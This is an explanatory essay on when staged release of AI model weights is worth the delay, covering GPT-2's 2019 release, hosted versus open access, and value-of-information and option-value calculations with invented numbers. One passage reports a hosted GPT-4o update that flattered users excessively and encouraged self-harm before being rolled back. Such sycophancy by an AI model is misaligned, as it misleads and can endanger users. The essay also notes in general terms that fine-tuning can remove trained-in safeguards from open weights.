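# When extra stages in releasing AI model weights are worth the delay

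## What staged release is and what choice it poses

Staged release means publishing an artificial intelligence model in steps instead of all at once. A developer first releases a weaker version of the model, or lets a limited group of people use it, and watches what happens before deciding whether to go further. The last step, if the developer takes it, is full release, which lets anyone download and keep the strongest version. Developers take the earlier steps mainly because full release is permanent. Waiting also has drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the developer can expect to learn or get done in the meantime.

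### Weights, hosted access and full release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the files that store them and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stricter label that also covers such things as training data and code. Only the weights matter to whether a developer can take a model back.

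The alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users reach the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software call the model). The developer can then watch how people use the model, refuse some requests, close an account or replace the model overnight. For example, OpenAI (2024) said in a comment to a US government agency that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hacking groups that were using OpenAI's hosted models. If those groups had downloaded the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI.

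### Why nobody can take weights back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights. People download the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and OpenAI has no access to their copies.

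Deleting published weights quickly does not help much. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it elsewhere.

Patching fails for a similar reason. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old files. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are separate programs, which a user running the model at home can leave out. Safeguards trained into the weights last longer, but Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo them in any model, so a developer can only hope to make them hard to remove. *The 2026 Singapore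 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts the misuse of open-weight models as a concern all countries share, because the risks cross borders irreversibly and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

Some obstacles to using a model remain after its release. It is harder to find once its developer stops distributing it, and a large model is expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more. These obstacles slow a model's spread, but they don't let the developer reverse the release, and the model becomes cheaper to run as other people find ways to compress it.

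### GPT-2, the founding case

The term "staged release" comes from OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had trained this language model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent text, at a quality people had not seen before. On 14 February, OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but published only a much smaller version. Three larger versions followed, and the table gives their size in parameters, the learned numbers in the model.

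| Date in 2019 | Version with public weights | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release so far; model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2 text |

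OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first, so older articles call the two smallest versions 117M and 345M. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) confirms the date of the last stage, 264 days after the announcement.

In February OpenAI withheld the model's weights mainly because it was concerned about misuse, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, and automated spam and phishing. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time for discussion. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

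OpenAI had no schedule of stages at that point. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that OpenAI began describing its refusal as a "staged release" only in May. It then defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time, which would let people assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects after each stage. OpenAI said it had weighed several factors before releasing the 355-million version, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others were likely to replicate the work, signs of actual use (with expert guesses about uses nobody could observe) and the strength of demand for beneficial purposes. Later arguments about when to release models are mostly about the same factors.

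By August, OpenAI intended to publish the full model within a few months unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Meanwhile, four research institutions were studying how persuasive the full model's text was, what extremists could do with the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output.

In one of those studies, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI said the small increase in the last step made it more inclined to release the full model, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Comparing each version with the one already public is a sound way to judge what one more release adds, but a developer who divides a release into enough stages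 will find every step small. The rise in credibility from the 355-million version to the full model was more than four times the rise in the last step alone.

OpenAI also finished the sequence to give later developers a complete example of a staged release, a reason that had little to do with GPT-2's risks. It kept to its plan even though other groups had released larger language models since August. Jack Clark, its policy director, had told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and would have to create them itself.

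### How the term came to cover access

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI staged access to the model instead of the release of its weights. It offered GPT-3 only through an API, first to a private group of testers, and reviewed each customer's application before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). It chose this approach partly because it could widen or narrow hosted access as it learned more, whereas it could do nothing about an open model "if it turns out to have harmful applications".

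Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged release methods from fully closed to fully open and classed these two quite different practices as staged release. The examples were GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer, Stability AI, offered a hosted version in 2022 before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman observed that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

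Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as experimenting with partial access before a full open release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar idea. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer can start with API access for registered users and widen access once monitoring has gone well. If the developer never intends to publish the model's weights, "staged release" may just mean a gradual launch. The decision is harder when the developer might release the weights in full. In that case, a stage can be either a limited release of weights or a period of limited access.

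These two kinds of stage have different weaknesses. When OpenAI published the smaller GPT-2 models, outsiders could do whatever they liked with them, including fine-tuning them for propaganda. This made the test realistic, but the model being tested was weaker, and each stage was irreversible. A hosted stage gives users the strongest version, and the developer can end it at any time. But hosted users work behind the developer's filters and can modify the model only as far as the developer allows, so the stage misses much of what people do with weights once they have them. OpenAI's 2024 comment therefore recommends that anyone assessing a planned weight release test the model after modifying it in the ways a malicious user could.

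### The choice at the end of each stage

When a stage ends, the developer can release the weights fully, wait through another stage, or withhold them. A developer that withholds the weights can still offer hosted access indefinitely. It can also later reverse a decision to wait or withhold, but not a release. This is a reason to wait, but not a sufficient one, because a developer that always waited on the grounds that release is permanent would never release anything.

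Delay can give a developer time to learn from more testing and observed use, which may show that the model is safer or more dangerous than the developer thought. It can also give people time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, describes both benefits in its account of GPT-2, where OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's 2024 comment gives a more concrete example of preparation, in which operators of critical infrastructure get a model early and use it to strengthen their defences. The comment compares this to the way security researchers customarily keep a software flaw quiet until the people responsible have had time to fix it.

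These two purposes justify delay under different conditions, though people often conflate them. Information is useful to the decision only if some possible finding would change the developer's choice. Time to prepare can be worthwhile even if the developer is certain to release, as long as somebody uses it.

The benefits that users forgo in the meantime count against both. Some of these are safety benefits. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a recent graduate, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model hindered work on countermeasures more than replication, because large language models were the best tools available for detecting text that such models had written. Casper and colleagues similarly say that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

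A rival may also release a comparable model first, as happened to OpenAI before the last GPT-2 stage, or outsiders may replicate the model from published descriptions. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In either case, people who want the capability have a substitute (another model or another route to the same one), so continuing to withhold the weights protects less than it did. A leak such as Stable Diffusion's has the same effect, though better security might have prevented it.

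### Prior, posterior and expected value

Weighing this takes a few terms from probability, which a used car can illustrate. Suppose a buyer is considering a car that the seller will not take back. Garage records show that 20 in 100 cars of this type and age have a failing gearbox, so before looking any further, the buyer should put the chance that this one does at 20%. This is the prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence.

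The car is worth $1,000 more than its price if the gearbox is sound, but the buyer loses $3,000 if the gearbox is failing. The expected value of buying is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability: 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $3,000 = $200. This is the average gain over many purchases like this one. Walking away gains nothing, so buying is better on average.

The buyer takes a test drive and hears a grinding noise. Suppose 60% of cars with failing gearboxes make this noise, and so do 15% of cars with sound ones. Out of 100 cars, 12 of the 20 with failing gearboxes would grind, and so would 12 of the 80 with sound ones. Half of all grinding cars have a failing gearbox, so the buyer's probability rises from 20% to 50%. This new figure is the posterior, the probability after seeing the evidence. The expected value of buying is now a loss of $1,000, so the buyer should walk away.

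The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the noise, it is 60 divided by 15, or 4. A quiet drive is also evidence, but weaker. Of the 76 cars that make no noise, 8 still have a failing gearbox, so the posterior falls only to about 11%.

A developer is testing the claim that its model is dangerous, and its evidence is whatever turns up during a stage. Unlike the garage, the developer has no comparable records, because nobody has a count of how many earlier models of the same capability did serious harm after full release. The prior therefore has to come from judgement, and two well-informed people can start from very different figures.

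## How to calculate what one more stage is worth

A stage is worth its delay if it improves the developer's decision by more than users lose by waiting. In the 1950s and 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of that improvement for business problems such as bidding and sampling. Their method uses only the expected values and posteriors from the used-car example.

### An invented example

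Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose between full release and withholding it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Full release is worth +100 if the model is safe and −900 if it is dangerous. Withholding is worth 0 either way. The developer's prior probability that the model is dangerous is 5%.

The expected value of releasing now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 95 − 45 = +50. This is better than 0, so a developer that had to decide today would release.

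To find the decision threshold, let p be the probability of danger and look for the value at which releasing and withholding are equally good:

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 0, so p = 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%.

In general, the threshold is the benefit of a safe release divided by the sum of that benefit and the harm of a dangerous one. The 5% prior is half the threshold.

These values are meant to cover everyone the release affects, so they may differ from the developer's own gains and losses. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates the two in a model of open-weight release. In that model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, while a social planner counts all of the harm. The planner also subtracts a one-time loss for damage that persists because nobody can recall the weights. The −900 in the example here includes that loss.

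### The value of knowing for certain

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) describes a construction company bidding for a contract without knowing its competitors' bids. A clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest one. The most the company should pay for this information is its expected profit if it learns the answer before bidding, minus its expected profit if it doesn't.

Let a be the action, s the unknown state of the world and u(a, s) the value of taking that action in that state. E stands for the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ for the value of the best action. Then:

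Value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The two terms differ only in when the person chooses. In the first term, the person chooses after learning the state, while in the second they choose one action before learning it and accept the average result.

A developer that knew whether its model was safe would release a safe one and withhold a dangerous one, for an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95. Without that knowledge, its expected value is 50, so perfect information is worth 45. Multiplying the 5% chance of a mistake by the resulting loss of 900 gives the same figure. No test, expert or stage can be worth more than this to the developer, because the most any of them can do is prevent every mistake.

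Real evidence is usually imperfect. Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a reprint of their book of 1961, developed ways to apply subjective probability to sampling problems, in which a person pays for a limited amount of data before deciding. If x is the finding, then:

Value of imperfect information = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The inner average in the first term uses the posterior given x. To calculate the whole term, we work out the posterior for each possible finding, pick the best action under that posterior, and then average the results, weighted by each finding's probability.

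The founders of the field measured the value of information in different ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists three versions: the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility (a measure of how much the outcomes matter to the person), and the highest price a person should pay for the information. All three give the same answer for someone who cares only about the average outcome, as the developer in the example does. They can differ for someone who would accept a lower average to avoid a very bad result.

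### What a six-month stage adds

Now suppose the developer can run a six-month stage that raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. How to estimate such rates is a separate and harder question. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 models like this one.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Safe | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Posterior probability of danger | 38.7% | 2.2% | |
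| Better choice | Withhold | Release | |

Most of the alarms are false, but the developer should still withhold a model after one, because the 38.7% chance that the model is dangerous is well above the 10% threshold. After a stage with no alarm, the developer should release the model, even though 200 dangerous models in 10,000 would be released this way.

If the developer follows this rule, it releases a safe model 90.25% of the time and a dangerous one 2% of the time. The expected value is 0.9025 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 72.25. Releasing now has an expected value of 50, so the stage's information is worth 22.25, about half as much as perfect information. The gain is 27 in harm avoided minus 4.75 in benefits lost to false alarms.

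This figure leaves out the delay. Suppose each month of waiting reduces the value of a safe release by 2, while the harm from a dangerous one stays the same. After six months a safe release is worth 88, and the expected value of running the stage is 0.9025 × 88 − 18 = 61.42. The net gain over releasing now is about 11.4, so the developer should run the stage.

If the stage took longer without detecting more, each extra month would reduce its net value by 0.9025 × 2 = 1.805, so it would break even at 22.25 / 1.805, or about 12.3 months. The value of perfect information limits how long any stage is worth waiting for. With these figures, even a stage that never made a mistake would not be worth a delay of more than 45 / 1.9, or about 23.7 months.

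The calculation also assumes that running the stage changes only what the developer knows. This is a standard assumption behind the theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average. *The Value of Knowledge* states that the experiment must not affect the state of the world in any relevant way, and that the person must have equivalent options before and after it. A stage can break both conditions. For example, if the weights leak during the stage, the developer can no longer withhold them.

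### When evidence is worth nothing

A weaker stage might raise an alarm for only 10% of dangerous models and still for 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 50 dangerous ones and 475 safe ones, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 50 / 525 = 9.5%. This is nearly double the prior but still below 10%, so the developer should release the model anyway. The developer should also release it if there is no alarm. Because the result doesn't change the decision, the information is worth nothing, even before accounting for the delay.

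A developer that withheld the weights after such an alarm would do slightly worse on average than one that ignored it, because it would avoid 4.5 in expected harm but give up 4.75 in expected benefits.

With the delay counted again, a safe release after six months is worth only 88. The threshold therefore falls to 88 / 988, or 8.9%, and an alarm would now be just enough to justify withholding the weights. Withholding after an alarm raises the expected value by about 0.3, but the wait lowers it by 11.4, so the developer is much better off without the stage.

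*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves the general rule that information has positive value if and only if there is some chance that the posterior will fall outside the "confidence set". This is the set of posteriors that leave the original choice optimal, and in the example it runs from 0% to 10%.

A third option can create a confidence set with limits on both sides. De Lara and Gossner give an example with two possible states and three actions. The first action pays 3 in state one and nothing in state two, the second pays 2 in both, and the third pays nothing in state one and 2.5 in state two. The second action is best whenever the probability of state two is between one third and four fifths. For someone who starts at one half, evidence is therefore worth nothing unless it could move the probability outside that range. A developer that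 can earn a steady, moderate return from hosted access may be in a similar position.

Evidence can also be useless if an organisation does not act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that evaluated its AI agent for five months. Findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed the version in production only three times. The paper argues that an evaluation is valuable only if its result affects what gets repaired, and it suggests that repairs were scarcer than information at this firm. The evidence is not conclusive, because a firm that saved up its changes and shipped them together would have left the same record. A developer has a similar problem if it would keep to an announced release date regardless of a stage's results.

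### How strong the evidence has to be

Odds make it easier to see how much evidence would change a decision. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. A threshold of 10% is odds of 1/9. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the finding, so the likelihood ratio needed to reach the threshold is:

Critical ratio = threshold odds / prior odds

An optimistic developer has a prior below the threshold and would release now. A stage is worth something to such a developer only if at least one possible finding has a likelihood ratio above the critical ratio. For a 5% prior, the critical ratio is (1/9) / (1/19), or about 2.1. An alarm in the original stage has a likelihood ratio of 60 / 5 = 12, so that stage qualifies. In the weaker stage, an alarm's likelihood ratio is 10 / 5 = 2, just below the critical ratio.

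A pessimistic developer, whose prior is above the threshold, would withhold the weights now. Only reassuring evidence could change its decision, so the stage must have a possible finding with a likelihood ratio below the critical ratio. With a 20% prior, the critical ratio is about 0.44. A quiet result in the original stage is just below that, with a likelihood ratio of 40 / 95, or 0.42. With a 30% prior, the critical ratio is 0.26, and the stage would have to catch more than 75% of dangerous models before a quiet result could justify release.

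The optimist therefore wants a test that safe models rarely fail, and the pessimist wants one that dangerous models rarely pass. The next table shows results for the original six-month stage under different priors.

| Prior of danger | Best expected value now | Value of perfect information | Value of the stage's information | Net gain after six months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 0.45 | −10.8 |
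| 5% | 50 | 45 | 22.25 | 11.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 90 | 49.5 | 39.2 |
| 20% | 0 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the threshold, where the developer is indifferent between the two choices and any evidence can settle the decision. The two pessimists lose nothing from the delay, since they would have withheld the model anyway. At 20%, however, the delay reduces the value of a safe release so much that even a quiet result no longer justifies publishing the weights.

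With the delay included, the stage gives a net gain for priors between about 2.9% and 18.8%. Models of technology adoption have a similar structure. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes one by McCardle, in which a firm should adopt a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower one, and pay for more information only when the benefit falls between the two.

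Two developers could therefore disagree about whether a stage is worth adding even if they agree on how well it detects danger and how much harm each month of delay does. One might put the prior probability that the model is dangerous at 1% and the other at 10%. More precise estimates of the detection rates would not resolve that disagreement.

They may also count the harm differently. If the developer in the example bore only a tenth of the harm, it would lose 90 instead of 900 from a dangerous release, and its threshold would be 100 / 190, or about 53%. An alarm would raise its probability of danger to only 38.7%, so it would still release the weights. The same stage would be worth 22.25 to society and nothing to the developer. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to have a say in what happens after an alarm.

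*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing each test's informational value against its burden, using the latest estimate of the model's risk. It notes that a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at real ones. The prior probability of success is then already low, so an expensive realistic test will often not change the decision.

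### Why a small amount of information may have no value

Later pieces of evidence can be worth more than the first. *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, 1984) shows that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, meaning that its value per unit approaches zero as the amount does. If larger amounts are worth something, the marginal value must then rise over some range.

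In the running example, if the false-alarm rate stays at 5% and the detection rate also starts at 5%, an alarm carries no information. Raising the detection rate adds no value until it reaches about 10.6%, and each extra percentage point after that adds 0.45. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds more generally that when the probabilities of the findings change linearly, the value of the information rises in straight segments that become steeper wherever a finding starts to change the action.

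This affects how long a stage should be, because the losses from delay begin on the first day. Suppose the detection rate rises steadily from 5% at the start to 60% after six months. A one-month stage would detect about 14% of dangerous models and leave the developer about 0.2 worse off than releasing immediately, while the full six months would leave it 11.4 better off. Under these assumptions, shortening the stage to one month as a compromise would be worse than skipping it.

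Radner and Stiglitz's theorem covers more than cases with a sharp threshold. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate its two main assumptions. The probability of each finding must change smoothly as information increases from zero. Some best choice must also change continuously with the amount of information and, at zero information, be the same whatever the finding.

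The proof starts with evidence that is pure noise, so the person takes the same action after every finding. A tiny amount of real information makes some findings slightly more probable and others slightly less. Because probabilities must sum to one, these changes cancel out and don't affect the expected value as long as the same action follows every finding. The person can also adjust the action a little, but the gain from this is smaller still. De Lara and Gossner find that when the best choice varies smoothly with belief, the value of information is roughly proportional to the square of how far the belief moves, so halving the movement leaves about a quarter of the value.

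Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to problems with infinitely many states and findings, and show where it fails. One exception is a person who is already indifferent between actions, like the developer with a 10% prior. Another is evidence that is rare but conclusive. In one of their examples, one finding can occur in only one of the two states, so it reveals the state whenever it appears. If the stage in the running example never raised a false alarm, its information would be worth 45 times the detection rate, so even a 1% chance of catching a dangerous model would be worth 0.45.

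The kind of evidence a stage produces is as important as the amount. Slightly better statistics about typical use, gathered over a few weeks, may be worthless to a developer that is fairly confident in its model. A stage in which someone might demonstrate a serious attack from start to finish can have value from the first day, but that value still has to outweigh the delay.

The value of extra information also depends on how one measures its amount. If the amount is the number of independent observations from a normal distribution, the first ones can have a positive marginal value, but Chade and Schlee construct such a case in which the value still grows at an increasing rate. They also prove that when the first unit has a positive cost and the theorem applies, relabelling the units does not remove the problem. They conclude that their conditions for a zero marginal value are strong, but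 that some form of increasing returns is hard to rule out in a general model. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, later gave a condition on the information alone that makes the marginal value at zero information zero, whatever the person's preferences.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it moves a decision-maker's beliefs on average. The same total can consist of many small movements or a few large ones. The first small amount of information always has positive marginal value if it comes in the best mixture for the decision, but almost always has none if it comes in the worst. A developer with little time should therefore work out which findings would change its decision and look for those, even if it is unlikely to find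 them.

### The same choice in medicine

Health economists have used this method for years, because health systems often have to choose between adopting a promising treatment and waiting for another trial. In *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (health technology assessment), Eckermann and Willan (2007) consider a new treatment that looks better than the existing one but might not be. The health system has three options: adopt it without more evidence, adopt it and run a trial at the same time, or delay adoption and run the trial first.

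The second option gives patients the treatment while researchers learn about it, but the trial is useful only if the health system can act on a bad result. Eckermann and Willan show that the information is worth less when reversing the decision is costly, because reversal is less often the best response and gains less when it is. Full release of weights is the extreme case, because it cannot be reversed. Evidence that arrives afterwards is too late for the decision to release, though it may help with other decisions, such as how to defend against the model.

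This leaves a choice between acting now and waiting for evidence. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) shows that when a decision is irreversible, delaying it for a trial is better if the information is worth more than its expected cost, including the benefits patients miss while they wait for treatment. Comparing 22.25 with the cost of six months' delay is the same test. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* adds that the time a trial takes also reduces the value of its results. Accounting for that time means fewer trials are worthwhile, and the best size for a worthwhile trial is smaller.

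Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, propose a rule for deciding when drug regulators have enough evidence to approve a drug. Regulators should stop asking for more research once the expected health gain from it is no greater than the health lost through delay.

In a hypothetical case from Krebs and colleagues, a new drug has an estimated 65% chance of curing a patient, against 55% for the standard treatment, but both figures are uncertain. A cure adds ten years of good health, and 500 patients a year need treatment. A trial would take two years to run and report. Its evidence would reduce the average loss from choosing the wrong treatment by 0.087 years per patient, or about 435.5 years of good health over the 5,000 patients who would benefit from the better decision. Krebs and colleagues estimate that patients would lose 127.4 years to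 the delay, so the trial has a net value of 308.1 years and the regulator should wait for it.

Krebs and colleagues may underestimate the loss from delay. They count only the health that patients lose during the two years of the trial, which makes sense if those patients can have the new drug afterwards. If they can't, each of the 900 who go without it loses about 0.88 years, by the paper's figures. The total loss is then about 790 years, far more than the trial is worth, so the regulator should approve the drug immediately. A developer estimating the monthly loss from delaying a model likewise has to decide whether waiting postpones the benefits or eliminates them.

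## Why irreversibility favours waiting, and when to stop

The developer in the example gains from a six-month stage because it can still withhold the weights at the end. Environmental economists described this advantage in 1974 while studying land that could not be restored once it was built on. Economists who study business investment later showed how large the advantage can be and how quickly losses from delay can cancel it.

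### What averages leave out

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. It proves that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project.

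Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. In the first, an owner develops a piece of land or preserves it. Developed land stays developed, but an owner who preserves the land can choose again in the second period, after learning what each use is worth. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land, and let θ be the unknown. An owner who expects to learn θ values preservation today at:

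B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

An owner who works with averages values it at:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first figure is never smaller than the second, because an owner who knows θ can pick the better use in each case. Developing now is worth the same to both owners, since it leaves nothing to decide later. Working with averages therefore undervalues only preservation, which keeps development possible. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have used averages anyway.

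The developer would make the same mistake if it reasoned that release is worth 50 today and only 0.95 × 88 − 45 = 38.6 after six months, so waiting loses 11.4. That conclusion is correct only if the developer will release the weights regardless of the stage's results. If it will withhold them after an alarm, waiting is worth 61.4.

### Two measures of option value

The difference between Fisher's two formulas is the quasi-option value, the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for an idea that depends on risk aversion.

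Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) uses a different measure. Their option value is the best a decision-maker can do when able to wait and learn, minus the best they can do when they must act now or never. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, building on work by Mensink and Requate, shows that they differ. In the running example, they come out as follows:

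| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 50.0 |
| Wait six months, then release whatever happens ("simple option value") | 38.6 |
| Quasi-option value | 22.8 |
| Wait six months, then withhold after an alarm (38.6 + 22.8) | 61.4 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value (61.4 − 50) | 11.4 |

The quasi-option value is slightly higher than the 22.25 calculated earlier as the value of the stage's information, because a false alarm after six months prevents a release worth 88 instead of 100.

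Releasing now can be better even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the same stage took 20 months, the quasi-option value would be about 24, but waiting would be worth only 36. Under Traeger's rule, the developer should release now only if the value of doing so exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. The Dixit–Pindyck measure is easier to use because it is positive only when waiting is better.

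One of Traeger's examples is a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the return before deciding gives a 50% chance of gaining 3, which is worth 1.5 on average before counting the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay destroys more than a third of that value.

### The investment threshold

Dixit and Pindyck compare a firm's opportunity to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The firm can invest now, later or never, but investing uses up the option.

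Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm misses the first year's sale, because waiting lets the firm avoid spending $800 on a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the possible loss would be too small to justify missing a year's revenue.

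Most projects keep changing in value. For these, Pindyck works through a model by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in which the value V of the finished project follows a random walk. The conventional rule is to invest once V exceeds the cost I. A firm that can wait should hold out until V reaches a higher threshold:

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the annual volatility of the project's value, and δ is the share of that value the firm loses by waiting a year. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, then β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. If σ is 30% instead, the project must be worth about 2.8 times its cost. If σ stays at 20% but δ rises to 8%, it must be worth only about 1.4 times its cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) similarly found that waiting until benefits are double the costs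 can be right for "surprisingly reasonable" parameter values.

A developer should not apply the factor of two to weights. In the running example, a safe release loses 24% of its original value in the first year, and setting δ to 24% gives a threshold of only 1.1 times the cost. The model also assumes that the project's value keeps fluctuating, so there is always more to learn, whereas the danger of a particular AI model is closer to a fixed fact that tests can gradually uncover. More uncertainty is probably still a reason to demand a larger margin before acting, and faster losses from delay are probably still a reason to accept a smaller one.

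### Why only bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derives a simple rule for timing. A firm should make an irreversible investment now if and only if:

Cost of delay > probability that the next news reveals a mistake × expected size of the mistake

In the running example, the stage raises an alarm 7.75% of the time, revealing that release would be a mistake. If the developer had already released the weights, its expected loss after an alarm would be about 294. Multiplying that loss by the probability of an alarm gives 22.8, the quasi-option value again. The loss from delay is 11.4, so the developer should wait.

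The rule has no term for good news. Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle": for a given current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. If the developer could find out whether a safe release was worth 150 or 50, with equal probability, it would have no reason to wait. Releasing the weights would have a positive expected value in both cases (97.5 or 2.5), so it would release them either way. The principle applies only to a developer that would otherwise release now.

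A large expected benefit is therefore a weaker argument for immediate release than it seems. Bernanke points out that a firm may be right to start now on a project with a small positive value while deferring one with an enormous value. Someone arguing against a stage has to show that the delay has significant drawbacks or that the stage is unlikely to reveal a serious mistake.

Uncertainty alone does not justify waiting either. Bernanke notes that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

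These results are simplest for all-or-nothing choices such as full release, but OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about quasi-option value need to be modified when development can take any level between none and full. The later *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, though there are exceptions. For projects that can be divided, Bernanke's rule is to keep investing until the gain from waiting equals the loss from waiting. This gives some support to releasing a small version early, if the developer is already confident that it is safe.

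### When the option is not real

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites a 2004 argument by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a real option requires a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. Delaying the release of model weights therefore gives a firm a real option only if someone is able and willing to withhold them after bad news.

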